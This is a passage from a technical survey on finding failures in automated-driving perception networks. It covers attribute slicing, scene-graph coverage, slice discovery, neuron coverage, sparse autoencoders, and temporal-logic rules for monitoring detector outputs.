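| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 5.7% | Not blurry, partly hidden | 22.1% |
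| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 (railways) | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 100% |

Some of these results depend heavily on the correction, which multiplies the observed difference between two groups by $1/(p_C + p_{\neg C} - 1)$. The factor is 2 for skin colour in Cityscapes and about 5 for blur in BDD100k. Because each precision was estimated from only 60 checks, the factor for blur could plausibly be between 4 and 10. All five of the weakest slices for BDD100k include "not blurry". It would be strange for a detector to miss sharp people more often than blurred ones, so errors in the labels may well have produced this finding.

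The 100% miss rate for RailSem19 is also doubtful. The paper lists this slice as 46 percentage points worse than average, which would make its miss rate 110%. The correction evidently gave a value above 100%, and the researchers or their software presumably capped it.

The apparent weakness on dark-skinned pedestrians in Cityscapes would be serious if real, but CLIP was wrong about roughly 45% of the people it labelled as dark-skinned in that dataset. If CLIP tends to give that label to people in shadow, the slice partly measures the effect of shadow. Developers would need human labels for a few hundred of these pedestrians to tell whether skin colour or shadow explains the weakness, and the answer would affect which images they want to collect.

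Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot find a weakness outside the predefined attributes. They compared it with methods that group failures without predefined attributes. Those methods found groups with high error rates, but it was often hard to tell what the images in a group had in common.

### Scenes as graphs

An attribute list can record that a scene contains two cars and a truck, but not how they are arranged. A scene graph adds the arrangement by representing objects as nodes and the relations between them as edges. A graph of the Tempe scene would include "woman in front of car", "bicycle beside woman" and "car in right lane".

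*S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) uses scene graphs to measure coverage. It builds a graph for each image, then removes details that should not matter, such as the numbers that distinguish "car 0" from "car 1". Two images count as the same scene if their graphs are isomorphic, meaning that the nodes of one can be paired with the nodes of the other so that all object types and relations agree. If the graphs do not record colour, an image with a red car directly ahead counts as the same scene as one with a blue car there. Adding a truck in the next lane makes it a different scene. Coverage is the number of distinct graphs in the dataset divided by the number of possible graphs.

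The number of possible graphs is very large, so S3C can also measure coverage of a single test condition. One condition is that the nearest lane to the left contains a car at one or more of five distances, from nearly touching to merely visible. There are $2^5 - 1 = 31$ possible combinations of occupied distances, excluding the case with no cars.

In the dissertation *SD4AS*, Toledo (2025) reports that 46,006 images from the driving simulator CARLA covered 26 of these 31 arrangements. Another condition required an empty lane to the left and a vehicle close ahead, a situation in which a car might change lanes to avoid a crash. Despite their number, the images covered none of this condition's 24 arrangements, mainly because the simulator's cautious autopilot kept its distance and the left lane was rarely empty.

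### Whether coverage predicted failures

To find out whether unfamiliar graphs lead to failures, the researchers trained a network to steer from camera images, using 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing. They counted a steering angle more than 5 degrees from the autopilot's as a failure, and the network failed on 362 of the 9,197 test images. They then calculated how many of the new failures (those in scenes without a training failure) had a graph that never appeared in training.

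| Contents of the graph | Distinct scenes | New failures in scenes absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 305 | 2.9% |
| Objects and relations | 8,821 | 47% |
| Objects, lanes and relations | 9,532 | 38% |
| Objects and detailed road structure | 22,987 | 63% |

More detailed graphs generally do better, partly because they divide the images into more scenes. If every image counted as its own scene, 100% of the failures would be in scenes absent from training. The graphs with lanes and relations did only slightly better than a version of PhysCov with a comparable number of scenes, which reached 35%.

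The table also does not show how many successes were in unfamiliar scenes. For the graphs with lanes and relations, 6,450 images had a unique graph. If the researchers split the images at random, about 1,290 of these were test images, and the network failed on roughly 8% of the test images in unfamiliar scenes, compared with about 3% of the others. Most unfamiliar scenes would therefore have caused no failure, even though failures were more common in them.

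Toledo also used a decision tree to describe the failures. One group of eight involved a truck close by on the right, a car to the left, another car ahead two lanes over and little oncoming traffic. The tree needed an average of 11 such conditions to separate a failure from the training images. Because it could choose among 484 features to separate only 72 classes of failure, its conditions may not explain the failures they describe.

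The results come from a steering network in a simulator that supplied the true positions of all objects. On real roads, another network would have to produce the graph, and any pedestrian it missed would also be missing from the coverage figure. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies graph-based coverage to recorded traffic from the Argoverse 2.0 dataset and to simulated traffic from CARLA.

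### How much of the error the attributes explain

The main objection to all these methods is that a team could cover every attribute people name and still never test the situations that are hard for a network, because engineers can hardly tell in advance which situations those are (concern SC-4). The objection is weaker if the named attributes explain most of the network's errors.

Some plausible attributes turn out to be irrelevant. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) found no apparent correlation between low contrast and low detection scores for a leading detector of the time. Other attributes matter, although few engineers would list them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that several detectors missed pedestrians more often when their legs were together, as they often are when people wait at a crossing. Hiding lower-body joints raised the miss rate by 21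 percentage points on average, compared with 5 points for the head. An engineer doing a common cause analysis of two camera networks would look for this kind of shared dependence on legs.

*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) compared the effects of a broad set of factors on three camera detectors and three lidar detectors. The detectors missed between 15% and 48% of the pedestrians in nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. For the camera detectors, the most important factors were distance, apparent size and occlusion. The lidar detectors depended more on whether the person was moving, and missed standing people more often. Weather and location, which are typical terms in an ODD, had little effect on either kind.

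Developers who test against an ODD checklist could therefore put much of their effort into conditions that hardly affect the detector, at least within the range of weather in this dataset. Kuznietsov and colleagues also found that the lidar detectors' errors varied with wind direction. The wind itself is unlikely to be the cause. Its direction may simply identify particular recording drives, so an attribute that predicts errors isn't necessarily one that developers can act on.

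A ranking shows which factors matter most but not how much they explain together. For yes-or-no errors, one measure of the explained share is

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(e_k - e)^2}{e\,(1-e)}$$

where $w_k$ is the share of people in group $k$, $e_k$ is that group's miss rate and $e$ is the overall miss rate. The weakest BDD100k slice in Gannamaneni and colleagues' results contains 14.2% of the people and has a miss rate of 22.1%, which leaves about 3.0% for everyone else. At face value, this slice contains more than half of all the misses. Yet dividing people into this slice and the rest explains only about 8% of the variation, because the network still detects most people in the slice and misses some outside it.

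A low share does not prove that the network relies on features that people have no name for, because more attributes would explain more errors, and some errors may depend on sensor noise that no description could capture. The S3C results are more direct evidence for the objection. With lanes and relations in the graph, 62% of the new failures occurred in arrangements on which the network had passed every training image. However, the network had failed on only 0.05% of its training images, so memorisation may explain some of the difference between training and new images. Even so, images that were identical in the chosen human terms were not equally easy for the network.

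### Filling gaps with generated scenes

When real images of a combination are too rare, a team can generate them. A simulator places objects according to a description, while a generative model produces images from text or from earlier frames. *WM-Cov* (2026) measures the coverage of tests that come from world models, which are generative models of how a scene develops as the vehicle acts. It classifies each test by ODD, interaction, risk, behaviour, type of failure and validity, meaning whether the outcome is admissible as evidence. The overall score combines single values with pairs:

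$$\text{Cov} = \alpha \sum_d w_d\,\text{Cov}_d + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Cov}_{\text{pair}}$$

Here $\text{Cov}_d$ is the share of possible values covered for dimension $d$, $w_d$ is that dimension's weight, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between coverage of single values and coverage of pairs. If a test set covers 90% of the single values but 40% of the pairs, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives a combined score of 65%. A team should report the two parts separately, since the combined score doesn't show how many pairs are missing.

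Including validity makes sense because generated scenes can be unreliable evidence in ways that recorded scenes are not. A generator asked for a woman pushing a bicycle at night may draw her riding it, and the image would then count as a test of a combination it does not show. Willers and colleagues warned that generated images can also differ from camera images at the data level, which is partly why Gannamaneni and colleagues chose real test images.

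A coverage score can't show whether failures on generated images recur on real ones, and neither can the S3C experiments, because their failures occurred in simulation. Comparing miss rates on real and generated images with the same attributes would test this directly. If a detector misses 20% of generated pedestrians in the rain but 5% of real ones, the generator probably causes most of the misses on generated images. The reverse error is more dangerous, because a detector that finds every generated pedestrian may still miss real ones.

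This check is hardest where a team needs it most, because the team generates scenes for the combinations of attributes it has few real images of. It can validate the generator on common combinations and assume that the result applies to rare ones, or it can stage some of the rare ones on a test track. Staging the Tempe scene would take an adult or a dummy, a bicycle and an unlit stretch of road.

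## Finding failures from the network's own representation

Engineers who test against scene attributes decide in advance which properties might matter. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that engineers should put more effort into examining the trained network. People describe an operating domain in terms of roads, weather and road users, while the network's actual operating domain rests on arrays of numbers. They expect that relying too heavily on the human description will give engineers false confidence and lead them to miss safety problems.

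Their example is a photograph of street art on a building, which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. An ordinary ODD does not exclude such a wall or draw a tester's attention to it. They think a more detailed ODD, more edge cases and more training data would close some of these gaps but would not fix the underlying misalignment, and the cost might be out of proportion to the benefit.

Engineers would still use the human description to design the network, then probe the trained network to find gaps in its actual domain. For each gap, they would check whether another part of the vehicle can compensate. They would retrain only if a gap posed a severe risk and they had no better remedy. The results would also guide monitoring, because fog or rain may be hard for people but not for the network. Weather had a weak effect on the six detectors that Kuznietsov and colleagues tested, which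 is consistent with this.

This is a two-page position paper without experiments. The street art example shows that a detector made an odd mistake, but not that interrogation would have found it beforehand. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible their approach is. The substantial obstacle they name is translating the network's internal model into an approximation of the real world that a safety analyst can use.

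### Grouping failures by similarity

Slice discovery algorithms look for groups of failures without a list of attributes. They take a trained network and labelled test images, and return groups of similar images on which the network does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps.

Domino first embeds the images. For photographs it uses CLIP, which gives similar images similar vectors. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as a set of overlapping clouds, and assigns each image to group $j$ in proportion to

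$$P(S=j)\; P(z \mid S=j)\; \left[\,P(y \mid S=j)\; P(\hat{y} \mid S=j)\,\right]^{\gamma}$$

Here $z$ is the image's embedding, $y$ its true label and $\hat{y}$ the network's prediction. The first factor is the size of the group, and the second measures how well the image's appearance fits the group. The bracketed term groups images with the same kind of error, and $\gamma$ sets its weight.

Suppose all the images show pedestrians, and the network misses 90% of those in group A and 10% of those in group B. For a missed pedestrian, the bracket multiplies the odds of A over B by 9 if $\gamma$ is 1, and by about 3.5 billion at Domino's default of 10. That factor is less extreme than it sounds, because an embedding has hundreds of numbers, so the appearance term can differ between groups by just as much.

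Finally, Domino describes the groups with the largest discrepancy between labels and answers. It averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, so that it does not describe every group of pedestrians as "pedestrian". It then picks the phrase, from thousands of candidates, whose text vector has the largest dot product with the difference.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known weak groups, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases a subclass was rare in the training data or had many wrong labels. In others the class usually appeared with a misleading second property. A real example of such a property is the chest drain that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Networks trained to detect collapsed lungs can come to rely on the drain and then miss patients without one, much as the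 hypothetical night-driving network misses pedestrians without a street lamp.

Domino found 36% of the weak groups that the researchers knew were there, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but still missed nearly two thirds. For photographs, the first phrase it suggested for a group was the group's name or a synonym in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security. Ryan and McDermid have the same fear about an ODD described by humans.

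### The source of the embedding

Domino needs only answers from the tested network, not its representation, and uses CLIP to determine which failures are similar. PlaneSpot, another slice discovery algorithm, groups images by their activations in the tested network's last hidden layer and by the network's confidence.

Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino's grouping step on both kinds of embedding. They measured what share of the ten most typical images in each discovered group belonged to the known weak group. For photographs and real trained networks, the tested network's own activations scored nearly 15 percentage points lower than CLIP. BiT, which learned from images without text, did as well as CLIP in this comparison, so knowledge of language does not explain the difference.

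The gap was much smaller when the weakness came from a misleading property. A network that relies on street lamps has to represent them in some form, so its activations probably separate lit pedestrians from unlit ones. But if wheelchair users were rare in training, the network may never have learned to distinguish them from other pedestrians, so another model's embedding is more likely to group wheelchair users together.

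However, this test favours embeddings that group images as people do, because all the weak groups came from human labels. It doesn't measure how well the tested network's activations reveal failures that share a feature nobody has named. If a detector's misses share only a certain combination of contrast and texture, CLIP might scatter them over many groups, each with a slightly raised miss rate. An engineer looking at Domino's results would then see nothing unusual. Grouping by the detector's own activations might bring those misses together, but the engineer would have to work out what the images had in common.

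### Whether people interpret the groups correctly

Even a well-formed group of failures can mislead the person who looks at it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs, with the network's errors marked, and described where the network underperformed. The network's task was to recognise one of five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the network's errors.

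To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to search for matching photographs of the same object and confirmed up to 40 of them by hand. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of these (51%) were correct.

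| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Both algorithms did significantly better than random errors on the number of images that fitted the description, but only Domino did significantly better on the share of correct descriptions. The two algorithms group images differently, so the study does not show whether the source of the embedding caused the difference in their results. Using CLIP to find the photographs for checking may also have favoured Domino, although the ranking stayed the same with the other retrieval methods that Johnson and colleagues tried.

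Descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups were no more likely to be correct if they fitted most of the group. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms select errors. For example, a detector might miss 10 of 200 pedestrians with umbrellas, the same 5% rate as for other pedestrians. If an algorithm puts those ten in one group, anyone who sees it will blame the umbrellas, because the group leaves out the 190 pedestrians with umbrellas whom the detector found.

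The students also disagreed with one another. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. Safety engineers who know their cameras and roads might do better than students, but they would still have to test each explanation on new images before acting on it. Otherwise, a manufacturer could wrongly blame snow for missed stop signs and spend a winter collecting the wrong data.

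The choice of test images also affects this check. The network in the study recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. CLIP may favour clear, unobstructed views, so an engineer who uses it to search for "pedestrian with umbrella" should compare the result with pedestrians found by a similar search.

Later tools emphasize testing explanations more. In *VISLIX* (2025), experts examined 13 groups of errors from a car detector. One expert noticed that some supposed false alarms were real cars that the annotators had missed. Another suspected that snow was causing errors, searched for snowy images, and concluded that snow cover and poor visibility could affect detection. The expert based this conclusion on examples, so confirming it would still require comparing error rates.

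*GH-ESD* (2025) starts with possible explanations instead of groups. A language model helps propose relations between objects that might cause failures, a vision-language model finds objects that match each proposal, and a statistical test checks whether errors increase as the match gets stronger. This addresses the umbrella problem, provided the test includes the pedestrians the detector found. But the method depends on explanations that can be put into words, so it cannot easily find failures that people cannot describe.

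### Failure groups without a name

Domino describes every group of images with whichever candidate phrase scores highest. Because some phrase always scores highest, the phrase alone is weak evidence that the images share anything a person would recognise.

An engineer can check whether a group reflects a real weakness in the network without naming the group. If a network misses 500 of 10,000 pedestrians at random, some groups of similar images will contain many misses by chance, and an algorithm that uses errors to form groups will favour these. The engineer can fix the group's boundaries in the embedding space and then measure the miss rate on new images that fall inside them. If the rate drops to the overall 5%, the group probably arose by chance. Eyuboglu and colleagues used a similar safeguard by forming groups on one set of images and evaluating them on another.

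A group that passes this check is useful even without a name. Engineers can search recordings from test vehicles for images that fall inside it, have people label them, and use them for retraining. A monitor could also raise an alarm when a camera image falls inside the group. That would require defining the group by its embeddings, because true labels are not available while the vehicle is driving.

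Engineers cannot exclude a nameless group of images from the ODD in terms a driver would understand, or stage it on a test track. They could enter "image falls in group 17" in a fault tree as a basic event and estimate its probability from recordings, but a reviewer would have difficulty judging whether that probability holds in another city, or whether the same condition would also cause the lidar network to fail. The group's definition also depends on the embedding model, so engineers would have to define the group again if they replaced that model.

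### Sampling a learned latent space

Slice discovery starts from test images a team already has. Willers and colleagues propose a data strategy for identifying which images are missing. The team lists the relevant ODD factors, such as weather, road types and objects, along with technical factors such as sensor ageing and mounting tolerances. It then checks that the collected data contain the specified variations at the right frequencies.

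This list may overlook details of the raw data, such as a bias in the distribution of pixel values. As a second step, Willers and colleagues therefore suggest learning a more compact representation of the images, for example with a variational autoencoder, and sampling from it. This kind of network compresses an image $x$ into a short vector $z$ and reconstructs the image from it as $\hat{x}$. In a common version, training minimises

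$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second keeps $q(z \mid x)$, the distribution over vectors that the network assigns to the image, close to a standard normal distribution. A team can then draw vectors from the standard normal distribution, find those with few collected images nearby, and decode them to see roughly what is missing. For instance, the data might include wet roads and low sun, but few images of the glare they produce together.

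Willers and colleagues mention this technique as an example and say only that the team should sample the space "in a suitable manner". In practice, the autoencoder may leave out small objects that matter for safety. A distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 high covers about 0.02% of a 1,280 by 800 pixel frame, so omitting the pedestrian hardly changes the reconstruction error. Training the autoencoder on cut-outs of pedestrians would help, but the cut-outs would lose most of the surrounding scene.

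The autoencoder also learns only from collected images. It can reveal unusual combinations of what those images contain, but it would probably not generate an e-scooter if none of them showed one. Its latent space also differs from the detector's own representation, so a gap in that space may be harmless to the detector, and the detector may represent two nearby images very differently.

### Neuron coverage

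An older idea was to choose tests according to the tested network's own activity. Software testers measure how much of a program's code their tests execute, but this is nearly meaningless for a network, which runs much the same code on every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{\left|\{\,n \in N : f(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

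Here $T$ is the test set, $N$ the set of neurons, $f(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, and $t$ a threshold. In DeepXplore's experiments, a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. Further tests could try to activate the rest.

Neuron coverage can reach 100% without testing the images a network gets wrong. If a network has one neuron for legs and another for street lamps, a single image of a pedestrian under a lamp activates both and gives 100% coverage. Adding an image of a pedestrian on an unlit road does not increase coverage, even if that is the image the network gets wrong.

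Researchers then developed finer measures, which divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections or record which neurons in a layer are the most active. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool for computing six of them and applies them to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft along a taxiway. Most of the evidence does not support the claim that higher coverage finds more faults.

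Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended an earlier study critical of neuron coverage, using four datasets and nine networks. Attacks that use the network's gradients to find harmful changes to pixels uncovered more defects than a method that alters images to raise coverage. Retraining on altered images that raised coverage produced no better networks than retraining on altered images that did not. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding coverage as a goal made a gradient-based attack less effective.

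*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the earlier methods probably found faults because they searched for adversarial images, not because they raised coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its conclusion in its title. Much of this evidence concerns deliberately altered images, so some measure of coverage might still help to select ordinary road scenes. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues critically review a newer criterion that considers each layer and the distribution of its activations.

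### Features discovered without labels

Part of the problem with neuron coverage is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Networks may represent more features than they have neurons by using combinations of neurons, a phenomenon that researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. Unlike a concept probe, it needs no labelled examples, so it can find features that no engineer thought to look for. A common version computes

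$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a,\, k)\right), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

Here $a$ is the tested network's representation at one layer. TopK sets all but the $k$ largest values to 0, and ReLU does the same to any negative ones. Training adjusts the two matrices so that the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ comes close to $a$. *Position* (2025) explains that $z$ can have more numbers than $a$, but only a few of them can be nonzero for any input. Each number in $z$ is a candidate feature, and a person then has to work out what it stands for.

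People usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, which can lead to the same mistakes as looking at a group of failures. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore requires that explanations also be testable in controlled experiments and allow precise intervention in the network. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws on this work to study a network that classifies images of aircraft.

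Two studies from 2026 apply the technique to end-to-end driving planners, which compute a path directly from camera images and other inputs instead of passing detected objects to separate planning software. The planners' features therefore mix perception with driving decisions.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied two planners that score many possible paths. They interpreted features by looking at the images that activate them most, grouping features that activate together, mapping which pixels contributed to each feature, and removing individual inputs. They found several features for a car ahead, which differed in sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. They concede that assigning a clear meaning to every feature is generally not feasible.

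Some of their findings would be hard to obtain from a list of scene attributes. Removing the rear camera from the planner iPad did not change any feature's activation, so the planner apparently ignored that camera. In the planner GTRS, a "car ahead" feature influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the data, where a close car ahead often coincides with a junction or traffic light. An engineer could turn this explanation into a test by collecting scenes with a red light and no car ahead.

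They then switched off three GTRS features, chosen for their influence on the scores rather than for any meaning. One had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two correlated closely with it. The table gives results on the driving benchmark NAVSIM, where higher scores are better.

| Measure | With all features | With three switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
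| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

This is an example of using features without naming them. The planner improved but made less progress, so it was driving more cautiously. The experiment does not show whether the three features represented a specific error or a general tendency to drive boldly. Motzkus and Bernhard report no comparison with switching off three other features.

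Inserting the autoencoder also affected the planner. Although it reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the representation, it lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496. A larger autoencoder, with no features switched off, raised the score to 0.552. A small reconstruction error can therefore change how the planner drives, so part of any difference between versions may come from the autoencoder rather than the features under study.

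In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a planner with a single front camera. Features that tended to activate together formed four clusters, corresponding to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the intended route (straight, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy. The planner receives the intended route as an input, which makes this result less impressive. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, about two thirds of the variation in the features came from the route and the vehicle's past motion, independently of the image.

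They tested the visual features more directly by editing images. They turned green lights red, or added stop signs or pedestrians, while keeping the other inputs fixed, and recorded which features changed. They then artificially strengthened each changed feature and measured whether the planner braked harder. If a feature represents a reason to stop, the planner should brake harder both when an edit raises that feature and when they strengthen it artificially.

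The two effects had the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues describe the agreement as consistently positive but acknowledge that some features that respond to the image do not have a clearly corresponding effect on braking. Imperfect edits may explain part of the mismatch. An engineer who labelled a feature "red light" from its response to edited images would still know little about its effect on braking.

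Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to help the planner choose among its candidate paths, which reduced the average distance from the recorded path by 3.44%. Using the original activations instead of the sparse features achieved 80% of that improvement, so most of the benefit did not depend on separating the features. They list as a limitation that all of these tests compared planned paths with recordings, and none let the planner drive and respond to the consequences of its own decisions.

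Neither study tested whether engineers find more failures with sparse autoencoders than with slice discovery or a list of attributes. To compare these methods, engineers could predict where a network will fail and then check their predictions on new images, following the design of Johnson and colleagues. Engineers would also have to repeat the work after each update of the network, as with concept probes. Ryan and McDermid expect a similar problem with their own proposal, because retraining a network to close one gap can change its actual operating domain elsewhere and require changes to the safety measures around the network.

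## Requirements on perception outputs and vehicle behaviour

Engineers can also leave a network's representation alone and write requirements for its outputs, or for what the vehicle does with them. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, recommends starting with a property of the whole vehicle. For automatic emergency braking, that property could be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{dist}(\text{ego}, \text{object}) > \Delta\big)$$

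Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", "ego" is the vehicle under test and $\Delta$ is the minimum distance. The formula does not mention the network's inputs or outputs, so the network's developers have no target of their own. Researchers have tried several ways to get closer to one.

### Objects that change class or vanish

Engineers can check a detector's output against facts about how objects behave, without true labels or knowledge of which features the detector uses. For example, a cyclist does not turn into a pedestrian within a tenth of a second, and a car in the middle of an image does not vanish unless something hides it.

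Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) for writing these rules. Its formulas refer to the objects in each frame, their classes, confidence values and boxes, and the time between frames. One requirement is that the system must classify every new object within one second, after which the object must keep its class until it disappears. In slightly simplified notation, the second half of this rule is

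$$\Box\,\forall i@x.\;\Big[C(i) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \Box\,\forall j.\,\big((\mathcal{F}-x \ge 1 \,\wedge\, j = i) \Rightarrow C(j) = C(i)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\Box$ means "in this frame and every later one". For each object $i$, the formula stores the current frame number as $x$. $C(i)$ is the object's class in that frame, or 0 if it has not yet been classified. $\mathcal{F}$ is the number of the frame being examined, so $\mathcal{F}-x \ge 1$ selects later frames. If an object $j$ in a later frame has the same identity number as $i$, it must also have the same class.

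Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked the rule on six frames from the KITTI driving dataset, using the output of the SqueezeDet detector. The frames are 0.04 seconds apart. The table follows one identity number, with widths calculated from the box coordinates.

| Frame | Class | Confidence | Width of box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist | 0.75 | 211 |
| 1 | Cyclist | 0.57 | 206 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 0.65 | 213 |
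| 3 | Cyclist | 0.59 | 212 |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.80 | 107 |
| 5 | Cyclist | 0.62 | 189 |

The output breaks the rule in frame 2. The width of the box hardly changes, so the detector evidently found the same object and relabelled it. In frame 4, the box is only half as wide. The detector also drew a narrow pedestrian box inside the cyclist's box in frames 0, 3 and 5, so in frame 4 it probably failed to detect the cyclist, and the identity number passed to the narrow box. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned the numbers by hand and acknowledge that the numbers do not follow every object correctly. In a vehicle, tracking software assigns them, and a monitor could report a tracking error as a change of class. STPL can instead match objects by the overlap of their boxes, but this makes the formulas more complicated.

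The output for the woman in Tempe would have broken this rule 0.4 seconds after the first detection, if "other" counts as a class. A violation shows that the classification is unstable but not which class is right, so engineers still have to decide how the vehicle should respond.

People writing requirements also have to decide how much instability in perception outputs to accept. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring the right class in at least four of five frames. A rule in the project slides *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* requires a confidently detected cyclist to remain classified as a cyclist for the next five frames. One recording breaks this rule because the detector reports no cyclist in frames 84 and 85. A relaxed version also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's position. That would be reasonable for a vehicle that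 brakes for anyone in its path. But it would have accepted a dangerous error in Uber's 2018 system, which discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed.

A further STPL rule covers objects that vanish:

$$\Box\,\forall i@x.\;\big[(\text{confident}(i) \wedge \text{far from border}(i) \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{gone}(i)) \Rightarrow \text{occluded}(i)\big]$$

The symbol $\bigcirc$ means "in the next frame". An object counts as occluded if its box overlaps another object's box in the same frame or across the two frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used this rule to check human labels rather than a detector's output. They found that annotators had marked objects as "largely occluded" inconsistently in 17 of the 21 sequences of KITTI's tracking benchmark. A team that runs such rules on annotated data may therefore find mistakes in its ground truth.

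Detectors sometimes lose objects that stay in view. *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018) compares the detector YOLO's counts with human counts on 180 images, taken one second apart by three fixed cameras. In a New York alley, two cars stayed in view for about 20 seconds, but YOLO's count varied between zero and two. Later detectors are more accurate, but average accuracy on single images still does not measure this instability.

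Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built *PerceMon*, a tool that checks similar rules while a system runs. One rule requires that any object detected with a confidence above 0.8, away from the image edges, was also detected in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. They ran the tool with YOLO and a tracker in CARLA, in scenes that included a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping into the road. Checking this rule took 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and about 0.5 milliseconds with ten, which is fast enough for a camera that delivers a frame every 40 milliseconds. The paper does not report how often the detector broke the rules.

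The PerceMon rule has no exception for objects that come out from behind something. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector recognises her at once with a confidence of 0.85, the correct detection violates the rule, though it would not if the detector's confidence rose gradually.

Consistency rules are useful because they do not depend on the network's own confidence. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) reports that simple checks, such as one that flags an object whose class changes rapidly in a video, found errors that the network had made with high confidence, which a monitor based on uncertainty would miss. The paper also used violations to generate approximate labels, and retraining on them improved model quality by up to 46% in relative terms.

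These rules apply only to objects that the detector reports at some point. A detector breaks none of them if it never detects a pedestrian, or if it labels a woman with a bicycle a cyclist in every frame. The hypothetical network that depends on street lamps could be consistent on an unlit road by missing everyone there. Hekmatnejad and colleagues partly address this with a rule that a car driving towards the vehicle must also have been present in the previous frame. In a scene from nuScenes, the rule exposes a car that is missing from one frame and present in the next. The rule helps in testing, but during driving it would reveal the miss only after the car had appeared.

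### Driving rules over scene graphs

A traffic rule concerns the vehicle's relation to its surroundings. To check one, a monitor needs a description of the scene, but that description does not have to come from the driving software. Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, write rules over the same kind of graph that S3C uses to measure coverage. In simplified notation, one of the rules is

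$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{in}(\text{ego}, \text{opposing lane})$$

For each frame, the monitor checks whether the graph has an edge that places the vehicle in an opposing lane. A small state machine updates its state using the true-or-false result. The rule against driving in an opposing lane needs only the states "no violation so far" and "violated". A rule about stopping at a junction also needs a record of whether the vehicle stopped before entering. If the graph places the vehicle inside the junction while the machine is still in the state "has not stopped", the machine moves to "violated".

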